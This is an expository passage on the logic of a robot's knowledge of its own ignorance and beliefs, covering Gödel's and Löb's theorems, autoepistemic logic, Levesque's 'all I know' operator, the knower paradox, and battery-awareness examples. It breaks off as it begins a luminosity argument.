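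This causes no trouble for a short directory, whose consistency the robot can check with a model. The trouble starts when the robot reasons about the whole theory it reasons with. Let T be that theory, and suppose it contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Gödel's second theorem says that if T is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. From this we can derive that T can't prove that it leaves Mike's number open:

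1. T can prove the following: if T is inconsistent, then T proves that Mike's number is 555-0100.
2. Suppose T can also prove that T does *not* prove that Mike's number is 555-0100.
3. From lines 1 and 2, T can prove that T is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T is therefore inconsistent.

So a consistent T never proves the sentence in line 2, even if that sentence is true. The same argument works if any other sentence replaces the one about Mike. Perlis, in *Autocircumscription*, credits this general form to Gödel and the logician Martin Löb, and concludes that something must be added to the robot's theory before the robot can state its own ignorance.

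Despite the theorem, T can still prove things about part of the robot's memory. With a little arithmetic, the robot can treat the directory as an object and prove that no number for Mike follows from it. But McCarthy wanted the robot to conclude that it can't get the number by reasoning at all, which is a claim about everything the robot believes.

### Getting round the theorem

McCarthy's solution borrows an idea Gödel published in 1940. Gödel wanted to show that the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, two disputed principles about infinite sets, don't contradict the rest of set theory. He couldn't prove that set theory is consistent, so he proved *relative consistency*, meaning that if set theory is consistent, it remains so when these two principles are added. McCarthy applies the idea to not knowing. The robot concludes only that if its beliefs are consistent, a certain sentence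 doesn't follow from them. McCarthy expected the cases that matter in AI to avoid the complications Gödel faced.

Mike's number is such a case. Suppose T contains arithmetic and many facts about batteries and stairs, but its only axioms about telephone numbers are directory entries for people other than Mike. Let Telephone′ be a function that gives 555-0101 for Mike and agrees with Telephone for everyone else.

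1. Suppose T proves Telephone(Mike) = 555-0100.
2. Write Telephone′ in place of Telephone throughout the proof. Every axiom it uses is still provable in T, because the directory entries concern other people and the remaining axioms don't mention telephones.
3. T therefore proves Telephone′(Mike) = 555-0100.
4. By definition, Telephone′(Mike) = 555-0101.
5. T therefore proves 555-0100 = 555-0101, so T is inconsistent.

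So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove that Mike's number is 555-0100. The same argument works for every number except 555-0101, and for that one the robot can redefine Telephone′ to give Mike 555-0100. The two definitions of Telephone′ correspond to the two models, but here they serve as instructions for rewriting a proof, and the robot can carry out the argument within T itself. If T included the statement that Mike has the same number as Mary, the argument would fail at line 2, as it should, because Telephone′ gives them different numbers.

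The robot's beliefs must still be consistent, and the robot can't prove that they are. But assuming this adds little risk. A robot that trusts its proof that it should recharge already relies on its beliefs being consistent, since inconsistent beliefs would prove everything, including that it should stay where it is.

Perlis shows how to build this assumption into the robot's theory. His method adapts *circumscription*, McCarthy's technique for assuming that a predicate applies to as few things as possible. Let K be a predicate that applies to the names of formulas and means "I have concluded". Let A[P] be the robot's axioms, which use the symbol P, and let W[P] be the formula in question. For a substitute Z, Perlis adds the axiom:

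(A[Z] ∧ ¬W[Z]) → ¬K('W[P]')

If the axioms still hold when Z replaces P, but the formula W[P] becomes false, the robot has not concluded the formula. In the telephone case, P is Telephone, Z is Telephone′, and W[P] is Telephone(Mike) = 555-0100. The robot proves both parts of the condition, so it can add the belief that it hasn't concluded that Mike's number is 555-0100.

Perlis proves that if the original theory is consistent and has no axioms about K, the enlarged theory is also consistent. He also proves that the enlarged theory never classes a sentence as unconcluded if it follows from the original theory. The method avoids Gödel's theorem because these guarantees concern the robot's original beliefs, without the additions. The logic remains first-order because K is a predicate and formulas have names. But someone has to find a suitable Z, and no program can always do so.

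The method can also show that other people don't know something. McCarthy (1997), in *Modality, Si! Modal Logic, No!*, cites a 1991 paper by Sarit Kraus, Perlis and John Horty that uses it to show how President Bush could reason that he didn't know whether Mikhail Gorbachev was standing or sitting. Bush could also reason that Gorbachev didn't know whether Bush was standing or sitting.

Perlis distinguishes "I have not concluded p" from "p is false". Suppose the robot knows that Mary or Mike is at home, but not which of them. It should conclude that it doesn't know that Mary is at home and doesn't know that Mike is. If it then treats whatever it doesn't know as false, it will conclude that neither is at home, which contradicts what it knows. It needs a further premise to infer that something is false from not knowing it.

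### If I had an elder brother

Most people without an elder brother can say at once that they have none, even if nobody ever told them so. They reason that they would know if they had one, and they know of none. Robert Moore made this his standard example of reasoning from one's own lack of belief. Brachman and Levesque (2005) list it among the uses of missing information, under the heading of familiarity.

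Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, describes the beliefs of an ideally rational agent that reflects on them. His *autoepistemic logic* adds an operator L to ordinary logic, where Lp means "I believe p". Let A be the agent's premises. A set of sentences E is a *stable expansion* of A if E contains exactly what follows by ordinary logic from all of these together:

- the premises in A
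- Lp, for every sentence p in E
- ¬Lp, for every sentence p not in E

The agent is right about what it does and doesn't believe, and each of its beliefs is supported by its premises and this self-knowledge. Since E, the set of the agent's beliefs, appears in its own definition, we can't build it step by step. We have to propose a set and check whether it satisfies the definition.

Let B mean "I have an elder brother", and let the agent's only premise be B → LB.

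1. Suppose B is not in E. Then ¬LB is in E, and with the premise it implies ¬B. Nothing implies B, so the proposal passes.
2. Suppose B is in E. Then LB is in E, but LB and the premise together don't imply B. The proposal fails, because B has no support.

In the only stable expansion, the agent believes that it has no elder brother. If somebody produces the brother's birth certificate, the brother's existence becomes a premise and the earlier conclusion no longer follows, so the logic is nonmonotonic. TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) uses a premise of the same form, that if a concert is taking place, I know about it.

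Some premises have no stable expansion. One example is ¬LB → B, "if I don't believe I have an elder brother, I have one". If E were a stable expansion without B, it would contain ¬LB, and B would follow, so B would have to be in E. If E contained B, it would also contain LB, and nothing would imply B, so B could not be in E.

Other premises have two expansions. Suppose the robot's premises are "if I don't believe that Mary is at home, then Mike is" and "if I don't believe that Mike is at home, then Mary is". In one expansion, the robot believes that Mary is at home and doesn't believe that Mike is. The other expansion is the reverse, and the logic gives no reason to prefer either. The premise LB → B also has two expansions, and in one of them the agent's belief that it has an elder brother is supported only by itself. Kurt Konolige and others later tightened the definition of an expansion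 to exclude such beliefs.

Moore insisted that the inference about the brother differs from a guess about what is usual, such as that birds fly, though the two can look alike. A penguin is an exception to a rule that still holds for most birds, whereas an elder brother one didn't know about would show that the premise B → LB was false. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, think that Raymond Reiter's well-known logic of defaults actually formalised statements of Moore's kind.

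Autoepistemic logic specifies what an ideal agent should believe about its ignorance, but not how a robot can work this out. The clause about sentences not in E depends on every sentence that doesn't follow, and no program can list these in general. Moore (1984), in *Possible-world semantics for autoepistemic logic*, says that because the logic is nonconstructive, it was difficult even to prove that suitable sets of beliefs exist, and offers a semantics that makes this easier. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* drops the assumption of an ideal agent. Its reasoner takes time to draw conclusions and can look back at what it has concluded so far, and a computer implementation solves the brother problem in real time.

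### All I know

A list of what someone knows doesn't usually imply that they know nothing else. McCarthy illustrates the problem with a puzzle about a king who puts a white or black spot on the forehead of each of three wise men. He tells them that at least one spot is white, and in fact all three are. Each man can see the others' spots but not his own. The king asks them all three times whether they know the colour of their own spot. They answer no the first two times and yes the third.

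The king's announcement leaves seven arrangements of colours. A man who saw two black spots would know at once that his own was white, so the first round of noes rules out the three arrangements with one white spot. A man who now saw one black spot and one white would know that his own was white, so the second round rules out the three arrangements with two white spots. Only the arrangement with three white spots is left. But the solution assumes that the men know nothing about their own spots beforehand, and the story doesn't rule out that one of them has seen his in a mirror. As McCarthy notes, the solver has to derive the men's later ignorance from an assertion that they were ignorant at the start.

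Hector Levesque supplied a way to assert it in *All I Know* (1990). Let e be the set of worlds compatible with what the robot knows. The usual operator K requires only that p be true at every world in e. Levesque adds a stricter operator, O:

Op is true if and only if e contains *all and only* the worlds at which p is true.

Op means "p is all I know". Let d be the conjunction of everything in the robot's directory. Kd is compatible with the robot's also knowing Mike's number from somewhere else. Od is not:

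1. Od is true, so e contains every world at which d is true.
2. In one world, d is true and Mike's number is 555-0101. This world is therefore in e, and the robot doesn't know that Mike's number is 555-0100.
3. In another world, d is true and Mike's number is 555-0100. This world is also in e, so the robot doesn't know that Mike has any other number.

Ignorance now follows from the premise Od by ordinary logic, and no conclusion drawn from that premise ever has to be withdrawn. If the robot learns s, that Mike shares Mary's line, we replace Od with O(d ∧ s) instead of adding s to Od.

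Levesque proved that the stable expansions of a set of premises are exactly the sets of beliefs an agent can have if those premises are all it knows. For example, suppose all an agent knows is that if it has an elder brother, it knows that it does (B → KB). If it knew B, then KB would be true, and so B → KB would be true at every world. The agent would then consider every world possible, including those where it has no elder brother, so it wouldn't know B. Since the agent therefore doesn't know B, B → KB is true at exactly the worlds where B is false. These are the worlds the agent considers possible, so it knows that it has no elder brother.

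McCarthy thought the operator was not specific enough, because one often needs to say "all I know *about the value of x* is ...". He takes an example from a puzzle in which Mr. S learns the sum of two numbers and Mr. P their product. At one stage, all that Mr. P knows about the pair is its product and the fact that its sum is not the sum of two primes, though he presumably knows things about other subjects, such as his own name and where he lives. The household robot has the same problem, since to use O it would have to express everything in its memory, including what it knows about batteries and stairs, in a single sentence.

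Line 2 of the derivation also assumes that there is a world where d is true and Mike has the other number, which the robot would have to establish. Levesque's axioms justify this step with a principle that applies only to sentences that aren't logically valid, and again, no program can list all such sentences for first-order logic. Perlis had already noted that the quantified version of Levesque's approach lacks a semi-decidable proof procedure, and that Levesque didn't intend it for an agent's own calculations. Joseph Halpern and Gerhard Lakemeyer proved in 1995 that Levesque's axioms are incomplete. The operator is more suitable for a designer who can inspect the robot's memory from outside than for the robot itself.

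### What ignorance costs to compute

Whether it is harder to establish not knowing than knowing depends on the language in which the robot stores its beliefs. In *propositional logic*, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no quantifiers, not knowing is easier to establish. To show that q doesn't follow from the robot's beliefs, one needs only a single assignment of "true" and "false" to the basic sentences that makes the beliefs true and q false, and this can be checked quickly. To show that q does follow, one has to cover all 2ⁿ assignments to the n basic sentences, and no known proof method always does this briefly.

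Propositional non-consequence is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose positive answers have short, easily checked evidence. Consequence is *coNP-complete*, so its negative answers have such evidence. Finding the evidence may take exponential time in either case, but in propositional logic a robot can justify "I don't know" more briefly than some cases of "I know". Non-knowledge is harder to establish in first-order logic because the only models showing that a sentence doesn't follow may be infinite, and the robot can't write out and check an infinite model.

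Both answers are easy to compute in a simpler language. Suppose the robot's memory contains only plain facts and if-then rules that introduce no new objects, as in the database language Datalog. It might contain the rule "If x lives with y and y has number n, then x has number n". The robot applies its rules until they produce nothing new, which for a fixed set of rules takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of facts. If no number for Mike has appeared by then, none follows from the robot's memory. However, the robot can't store even "Mary or Mike is at home" in this language.

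Beliefs about one's own beliefs make the problem harder still. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that deciding whether propositional premises have a stable expansion is complete for the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, one level above NP. Roughly, the program has to guess what the agent believes, and to check each guess it has to work out what follows and what doesn't. Riccardo Rosati (2000) placed the satisfiability of formulas in Levesque's propositional logic at the same level. But if d contains nothing about the robot's beliefs, deriving ignorance from Od is just as hard as propositional non-consequence. The extra difficulty comes from premises such as "if I had an elder brother, I would know".

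These are worst cases, and a robot with a few hundred well-organised facts may never encounter one. A designer who can't rely on avoiding them has to limit the search.

### The telephone that did not ring

Schubert defines "know" by what a bounded procedure, ASK, can establish. His robot takes a "no" from ASK to mean "I don't know", so it can establish that it doesn't know Mike's number by running ASK once. Church and Turing's result doesn't rule this out, because ASK doesn't have to find every proof. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule it out either, because a "no" from ASK no longer implies consistency. If the robot's two directories disagree about Mary, ASK may still return "no" for Mike's number, as long as it doesn't use the contradiction to prove things about him. Someone who asked the robot to ring Mike would agree that it doesn't know his number.

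But the robot loses half of what McCarthy wanted, because a "no" from ASK doesn't mean that the robot can't work the number out. If ASK stops after three steps of inference and the proof of Mike's number takes four, the robot will ring the operator when one more step would have given it the number. That mistake does little harm, but a robot that has to guarantee that nothing in its memory implies a gas leak would still need a model or a simpler language.

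A "no" from ASK is also not evidence that the sentence is false. Schubert imagines a robot telling its owner, "There were no phone calls while you were away." A nonmonotonic program might say this because it had failed to prove that there was a call. Schubert calls this strategy "extremely hazardous". The search for a proof may never end, and the strategy relies on the unstated assumption that the robot would have known of any call. That assumption could be wrong, for example if the robot was out of earshot when the phone rang.

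His robot instead reasons from premises about itself:

1. If the phone rings while I am conscious and within earshot, I hear it.
2. I remember such conspicuous events for at least several days.
3. I was conscious and within earshot the whole time, according to my records of when I was conscious and where I was.
4. I don't remember a call.
5. There was therefore no call.

If there had been a call, the robot would have heard it (lines 1 and 3) and would remember it (line 2), which contradicts line 4. This is the argument about the elder brother, except that the robot now has reasons to believe it would know. Schubert treats the question of whether cats have wings in the same way. The robot is familiar with cats, knows the major body parts of every familiar kind of animal, and doesn't know cats to have wings.

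Line 5 follows from the premises by ordinary deduction, so this step needs no nonmonotonic logic. If the robot only assumes some of the premises, the conclusion is less secure, but the robot can still tell which premises it depends on. If the owner finds a missed call, the robot can question whether it was in the hall at noon.

McCarthy also expected a machine to benefit from knowing which events it would notice if they occurred. But the robot needs a source for such premises, and each can fail. Line 1 is false while the vacuum cleaner is running. Line 2 doesn't help if the owner has been away for a month. Line 3 depends on a log that may have a gap in it, since a robot that loses power may not record that it did. Line 4 depends on ASK finding any call that is in memory. The robot can't confirm any of this by noticing that it remembers no calls, because it would also remember none if its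 microphone had failed. It has to compare its memory with an independent record, such as the telephone's own list of missed calls.

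## When do statements about one's own knowledge become contradictory?

A robot that stores its beliefs as quoted sentences can reason about those sentences much as it reasons about its battery. It can also construct a sentence equivalent to "the robot does not know this sentence". Together with two seemingly harmless principles, this sentence leads to a contradiction.

The robot only has to edit text to construct it. Let Diag be a function that takes a formula containing the variable x and replaces x with the formula's own quotation. Applied to 'Short(x)', it gives Short('Short(x)'), which means that the formula Short(x) is short. Now let Known be a predicate that applies to the sentences the robot knows, and let D be this sentence:

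¬Known(Diag('¬Known(Diag(x))'))

Diag replaces x in the formula ¬Known(Diag(x)) with the formula's own quotation, and the result is D itself. So D means that the robot doesn't know D, and a theory that can describe Diag proves D ↔ ¬Known('D'). The theory doesn't need quotation marks, because Gödel showed how to give every formula a code number. A theory with enough arithmetic can therefore refer to its own sentences, whether or not its designer intended this.

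The two principles are:

- Truth: Known('p') → p, for every sentence p.
- Necessitation: if the robot's theory proves p, it also proves Known('p').

The contradiction takes seven lines:

1. D ↔ ¬Known('D'), by the construction of D.
2. Known('D') → D, by the truth principle.
3. Known('D') → ¬Known('D'), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬Known('D'), from line 3.
5. D, from lines 1 and 4.
6. Known('D'), by necessitation, because the theory has just proved D.
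7. Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other.

The logician Richard Montague published this theorem in 1963. It needs very little mathematics, and *A Paradox Remains* (Petzolt, 2008) states it for Robinson's arithmetic, a weak theory of addition and multiplication.

The contradiction can be derived without the necessitation used in line 6, which is unrealistic because no real robot knows everything its theory proves. David Kaplan and Montague had already published such a version in 1960. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow 2023) lists its assumptions: the truth principle holds, the robot knows each instance of it, and the robot knows whatever follows by arithmetic from something it knows. Lines 1 to 5 are an arithmetical proof of D from the premise Known('D') → D. The robot knows that premise, so it knows D. By the truth principle, D is then true, so the robot doesn't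 know it.

The assumption about what follows by arithmetic can be very weak. *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox* points out that the robot only has to know the conclusion of one particular proof. So although limiting the robot's powers of inference helps against logical omniscience, it doesn't prevent the contradiction here unless the robot can't follow a five-line argument.

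Kaplan and Montague came to the paradox from a puzzle about surprise. A teacher announces an examination on one day next week and adds that the students won't know the day beforehand. The students rule out Friday, because by Thursday evening they would know. They rule out Thursday in the same way, and so on back to Monday. The teacher gives the examination on Wednesday, and they are surprised. Kaplan and Montague used a version in which a judge makes the announcement to a prisoner, and shortened the announcement until it mentioned no days and meant only "you know that this announcement is false".

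Beliefs can be false, so the truth principle doesn't hold for belief. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that a problem still arises if an agent merely believes that its beliefs are true. Suppose the agent believes the consequences of its beliefs, believes Believed('p') → p for every p, and, whenever it believes p, believes that it believes p. Let E be a sentence equivalent to ¬Believed('E').

1. The agent believes Believed('E') → E.
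2. It believes E → ¬Believed('E'), by the construction of E.
3. It therefore believes ¬Believed('E'), because Believed('E') would imply its own negation.
4. It therefore believes E.
5. Since it believes E, it believes Believed('E').
6. Lines 3 and 5 give it contradictory beliefs, so it believes everything.

Our description of this agent is consistent, but the agent's beliefs are inconsistent. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) states that, for predicates, "mere belief in soundness is already deadly".

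### Self-awareness without paradox, and paradox without self-awareness

Montague's 1963 paper was about necessity rather than knowledge, but his theorem applies to any predicate of sentences that satisfies the two principles. If we replace Known with True, the same construction gives the ancient liar paradox, a sentence equivalent to its own untruth, so the contradiction can arise without reference to anyone's mind.

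A machine can also have a lot of information about itself without running into the paradox. *Machine Self-Reference* describes a robot with a transparent front that stands before a mirror and copies its own program onto a board. Because the copy is outside the robot, the robot can have a complete low-level model of itself without containing a copy of itself that contains another copy, and so on forever.

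The sentence "my battery is low" can't generate the paradox, because it describes a charge and not a sentence. A theory with arithmetic also has a sentence C equivalent to "the percentage of charge in s₁ is less than C's code number". C is about itself, but it is true, because a charge never exceeds 100 per cent and code numbers are usually enormous. The truth principle and necessitation make the robot's knowledge of a sentence depend on whether that sentence is true and provable, but no axiom makes the charge depend on whether C is true.

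Most sentences about knowledge, like C, cause no contradiction. For example, from Known('Holds(LowBattery, s₁)') the robot can conclude that its battery is low. The contradiction arises only if the two principles apply to D.

### Why an operator normally escapes

The modal operator K attaches to a sentence, not to its name. The formula ¬Kp therefore contains p as a part, so the two can't be the same formula. The logic also can't prove D ↔ ¬KD for any formula D, because the seven lines would then make it inconsistent, and the two-world model of the telephone directory shows that it is consistent. An engineer could bring the contradiction back by adding D ↔ ¬KD as an axiom for some new letter D, but has no reason to.

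The closest an ordinary operator comes to such a contradiction is a *Moore sentence*, such as "Mike's number is 555-0100, and I don't know that it is". *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) studies sentences of this kind. This example is odd but not contradictory. It can be true, but the robot can't know it, because knowing the first half would make the second half false.

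The same paper discusses a sentence about two agents: "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." Bob can make this assumption, but Ann can't believe that he does. The sentence uses an additional operator for assumption, and the phrase "Bob's assumption" refers to what Bob assumes without stating it. The risk of contradiction grows as a designer gives operators more ways to refer to what agents think.

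Without such additions, an operator like K must be applied to a particular sentence, so a robot with only K can't express useful thoughts such as "Mary knows something that I don't" or "some of what I concluded yesterday was wrong". McCarthy wanted a robot to examine its beliefs critically and to have sentences about them that would help it revise them. With K alone, it can do this only for one specified belief at a time.

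Variables that range over sentences would let a logic express these thoughts again, but they can also bring back the paradox. In *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, Grim (1993) adds such variables to a logic and pairs every formula with a sentence that serves as its code. An operator that attaches to the code sentences can "reach around" to formulas that contain it, and the contradiction follows as before. Yet an operator that attaches directly to the original sentences remains consistent in the same system. Grim concludes that the paradox depends on how much a system can express, not on whether knowledge is grammatically a predicate or an operator. Perlis had argued in 1988 that modal logics are no safer than first-order ones once both have the same means of self-reference.

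### Repairs and what they cost

Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in 1986 that a designer can keep the predicate by applying the principles about knowledge only to sentences that correspond to formulas of an ordinary modal logic. D is still in the language, but the truth principle has no instance for D, so the proof stops at line 2. With this limit, the predicate has little advantage over the operator. The robot can write "Mary knows something that I don't", but the principles don't cover what follows if it knows that sentence. This is probably good enough for the household robot, because its reports about telephone numbers all fall within the limit.

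A robot that reviews its beliefs in general needs a way to avoid contradiction. One option is a hierarchy of languages, a version of which was proposed by each of Brian Skyrms, Tyler Burge and C. Anthony Anderson. Known₀ applies only to sentences that don't mention knowledge, Known₁ also applies to sentences containing Known₀, and so on. If D₀ is equivalent to ¬Known₀('D₀'), the principles for Known₀ don't apply to D₀, because it contains Known₀. The robot can know D₀ at level 1 without contradiction.

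The hierarchy splits the robot's single word "know" into levels, and sometimes the robot has no way to choose them. Suppose the household robot believes "I know everything that the warehouse robot knows about me", and the warehouse robot believes the same with the roles reversed. Each robot's "know" would have to be at a higher level than the other's. Saul Kripke made this objection to levels of truth in 1975.

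Perlis's *Languages with Self-Reference* (in two parts, 1985 and 1988) avoids levels by changing the usual principle that True('p') is equivalent to p. It makes True('p') equivalent to a rewritten p, in which "the negation of q is true" replaces "q is not true". For the liar sentence, this implies only that it is true if and only if its negation is true, which is not a contradiction as long as neither is true.

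If we define the robot's knowledge as belief that is true in this sense, the robot can prove and believe D, but it doesn't know D, because D isn't true in this sense. The robot has to assert a sentence that it also classes as not true, and it can't count everything it proves as knowledge.

Gorbow keeps necessitation and uses one knowledge predicate for all sentences. He replaces the truth principle with a single axiom, stated using a separate predicate True, that every sentence the agent knows is true. This avoids the contradiction because the system has no general step from True('D') to D. It proves a sentence exactly when it proves that the sentence is true, but it doesn't have True('p') ↔ p for every p. A further drawback is that the theory of truth Gorbow builds on can prove, for a certain property, that 0 has it, that 1 has it and so on for every number, but also that some number lacks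 it. These results don't formally contradict each other, but no one who takes the theory's numbers to be just 0, 1, 2 and so on can believe all of them.

A designer can instead prevent the robot from constructing D, and Johannes Stern has proposed a way to do this. Laan (2025) objects in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics* that this method has difficulty with statements about an object regardless of how the object is described, such as the statement that the robot knows *of* Mike's number that it ends in a zero.

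Others give up one of the premises. In *Montague’s Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic*, Dean (2014) rejects unrestricted necessitation because he thinks it conceals an invalid step between having a particular proof and there being a proof. A designer who follows him must decide which proved sentences the robot may count as knowledge. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) keeps the truth principle but weakens the assumption that the knower knows this principle. Everything the robot knows is then true, but the robot can't know this in full generality.

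That loss may be acceptable. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* reports a distinction Gödel drew in a lecture between objective and subjective knowledge. A mathematician might come to know that mathematics is sound through an argument from outside mathematics, perhaps an empirical one, without being able to prove it. Similarly, a robot could trust its memory on the evidence of its past accuracy, without a proof that its memory is reliable.

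Petzolt thinks no attempt so far is both consistent and satisfactory. He points out that two consistent theories can become inconsistent when combined. A designer who has made a "knows" predicate consistent therefore has to check for consistency again after adding a predicate for what is necessary or what will happen.

### A system that trusts its own proofs

Suppose the robot lights the stove only after it has proved that the gas valve is shut. Its designer might want it to be able to prove "if I can prove that the valve is shut, then the valve is shut". But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove "if I can prove P, then P" only when it can already prove P.

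Let □P mean "the theory proves P", which arithmetic can express through code numbers. The proof uses three facts:

- If the theory proves P, it proves □P.
- The theory proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- The theory proves □P → □□P.

Suppose the theory proves □P → P. As with D, we can construct a sentence L for which the theory proves L ↔ (□L → P). It then also proves the following:

1. L → (□L → P), by the construction of L.
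2. □L → □(□L → P), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
5. □L → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → P, from line 5 and the assumption that □P → P.
7. L, from line 6 and the construction of L.
8. □L, because the theory has proved L.
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where P is a contradiction. The robot therefore can't use as a premise that everything it proves is true. If the designer adds □P → P as an axiom for every P, where □ means "provable in the enlarged theory", the enlarged theory proves both that the valve is shut and that it is open. The designer can instead let □ mean "provable in the old theory". This is harmless if everything the old theory proves is true, but the new axioms then cover only the old theory's proofs, not all the proofs of the new one.

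The robot can still act on a proof once it has one, because it only needs the conclusion "the valve is shut" to light the stove. It needs the general principle when it has to rely on proofs it hasn't seen, for instance if it plans to do whatever a copy of itself proves safe.

Treating knowledge as an operator can stop protecting a robot from contradiction if the robot learns too much about its own program. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) gives a short proof of a theorem by William Reinhardt about machines that know arithmetic and everything that follows from what they know. Such a machine can't know both that its knowledge is true and which program generates it. If the robot knows that program e lists exactly the sentences it knows, then "I know p" becomes equivalent to an arithmetical statement, "program e lists p". Arithmetic has a sentence equivalent to "program e never lists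 this sentence", so the argument about D applies again. The robot may read its whole program, but it must then give up the claim to know that everything the program lists is true.

### "Will I ever stop?"

A program that examines itself can also predict only some of its own behavior. In another message to the foundations of mathematics mailing list, McCarthy (2006) observes that a program can look for errors in its own text, such as conditions under which it would divide by zero, and can find the simpler kinds of infinite loop. It can also simulate itself for any given number of steps. Simulating a thousand steps shows whether it stops within a thousand, but if it doesn't, it may stop at step 1,001 or run for ever.

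No cleverer method always answers the question, as Turing proved:

1. Suppose a program H always tells correctly whether any given program will ever stop.
2. Write a program R that obtains its own text and asks H whether R will stop.
3. If H answers yes, R goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, R stops.
4. H is wrong about R in either case, so there is no such program as H.

R obtains its own text much as D contains a description that leads back to D. But the result here is that no program always gives the right answer, not that anyone's beliefs are contradictory. The limit also applies beyond self-knowledge, because H would still fail to predict R if H ran on a different machine.

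Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which McCarthy illustrates with an operator who mounts another tape whenever the program requests one. A real robot with b bits of memory and no new input must stop or repeat an earlier state within 2^b steps, so in principle it is always possible to determine whether it stops. But McCarthy also gives a finite version of the theorem, which applies to practical questions. A program can determine whether another program stops within n steps, but it can't always do so in much less than n steps. If it could, a program could get the prediction about itself before the n steps were up and then do the opposite.

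The household robot therefore has no general shortcut to find out whether an hour's search for Mike's number would succeed. But if its designer has given it a timer that stops a search after ten seconds, it can know that the search will end by then.

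## Does being cold or low on charge guarantee knowing it?

A robot with a timer can know something about its own future thinking, namely that a search will end. McCarthy's notes on self-awareness contain a formula of a similar kind about the battery:

Knows(Machine, ∀s′ (LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

In English, the machine knows that no low battery will escape its awareness. The symbols work as follows:

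- s is the situation in which the machine has this knowledge.
- s′ is a variable for any situation, including later ones and ones that never come about.
- LowBattery(s′) means that the battery is low in s′.
- Aware(LowBattery(s′)) means that the machine is aware of this.
- Knows relates the machine to what it knows and to the situation in which it knows it.

A second formula adds a "not":

Knows(Machine, ¬∀s′ (LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

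Now the machine knows that it will not necessarily be aware of a low battery. McCarthy suggests that a sensor may be broken. If the "not" came before Knows instead of after it, the formula would describe a machine that lacks the assurance in the first formula but may not know that a low battery could go unnoticed, perhaps because it has never considered its sensor.

The two kinds of knowledge lead to different behaviour. Suppose the robot is about to carry a parcel upstairs, and its memory contains no sentence about a low battery. If it knows the first formula's conditional, it can conclude, as in the elder brother example, that its battery isn't low, because it would be aware of a low battery. A robot that knows its sensor is broken can't conclude anything from the missing sentence, and should perhaps estimate its charge from the hours since it last recharged.

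McCarthy sees little use in the sentence "I am aware that I am aware ..." by itself, but expects sentences of the form "If X happens, I will be aware of Y" to be quite useful. For example, a robot that is aware of its low battery goes to the charger whether or not it also notes that it is aware. But if it knows that it will be aware of a low battery whenever it has one, it can conclude from the absence of a warning that its battery is not low.

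The awareness can be intermittent. McCarthy calls an agent "subaware" of a fact if the fact comes into consciousness only when the agent considers an action that depends on it. The robot could go all morning without thinking about its charge and still be subaware of it, provided the charge came to mind whenever someone handed it a parcel to deliver.

### A sentence about a battery and a sentence about awareness

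Both formulas are about a battery, but Aware and Knows make them opaque, like the sentences about telephone numbers. The robot can be aware that its battery is low without being aware that its heaviest part is low, even if the battery is its heaviest part.

There is also a difficulty with s′. The quantifier ∀s′ stands outside Aware, while the variable appears inside it, so the formula doesn't specify how the machine thinks of the situation. Like Perry's professor, a robot that is aware that its battery is low at 14:05, but doesn't know that it is now 14:05, has no reason to move. Quotation can supply what is missing:

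∀s′ (LowBattery(s′) → InMemory('LowBattery(Now)', s′))

Here InMemory means that the quoted sentence is in the part of memory the robot reasons with, and Now is the robot's own term for the current situation. The conditional is first-order, but it needs names for sentences. An engineer can use it to describe a robot that has no such names. To know the conditional, the robot needs terms for its own sentences or concepts, or an operator that serves the same purpose, but it needs none of these to store "my battery is low".

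### False alarms and missed warnings

A low battery doesn't guarantee that the robot knows it is low, because someone may have cut the wire to the gauge. Similarly, Berker points out in *Luminosity Regained* (2008) that someone who is blind and paralysed might have hands without being in a position to know it. Even a working gauge may not be enough to guarantee that the robot knows.

Take the earlier gauge, accurate to within 5 percentage points, and the earlier limit of 20 per cent for a low charge. The designer can choose between two rules for when the robot stores "my battery is low":

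- If the robot stores it whenever the reading is below 25, it never misses a low battery. But a charge of 27 may give a reading of 22 and cause a false alarm.
- If the robot stores it only when the reading is below 15, it never has a false alarm. But a charge of 18 may give a reading of 17, and the robot misses it.

With the cautious threshold of 25, McCarthy's conditional is true as long as the gauge works and "aware" means only that the sentence is in memory. That is a weak requirement, since a robot that always stored "my battery is low" would also meet it. Knowledge requires more. Suppose the charge is 18 and the reading is 22. The robot stores a true sentence, but it would have stored the same sentence if the charge had been 27 and the reading still 22. It is right partly by luck, so it doesn't seem to know that its battery is low.

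If "aware" implies knowledge, the conditional is therefore false under either rule. To always know when its battery is low, a robot would need a gauge with no error near 20 per cent charge.

### From dawn to noon

*Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), a book by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, argues that there is no realm where everything is open to us. His 1996 article *Cognitive homelessness* describes a constant temptation in philosophy to suppose that there is a realm where "nothing is hidden from us", which for Descartes was one's own mind. Feelings might seem to belong to such a realm, because no gauge comes between a person and a feeling of cold.

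Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if, whenever people are in it, they are in a position to know that they are. Someone can be in a position to know something without thinking about it, so a distracted person who fails to notice a pain is not a counterexample to the claim that pain is luminous. But someone who is in a position to know something, and has done what they can to decide whether it is true, does know it.

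Imagine a woman who feels freezing at 6 a.m., warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. She concentrates all morning on whether she feels cold. Six hours contain 21,600,000 milliseconds, so we can number the moments from t₀ at dawn to t₂₁₆₀₀₀₀₀ at noon. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument with four premises:

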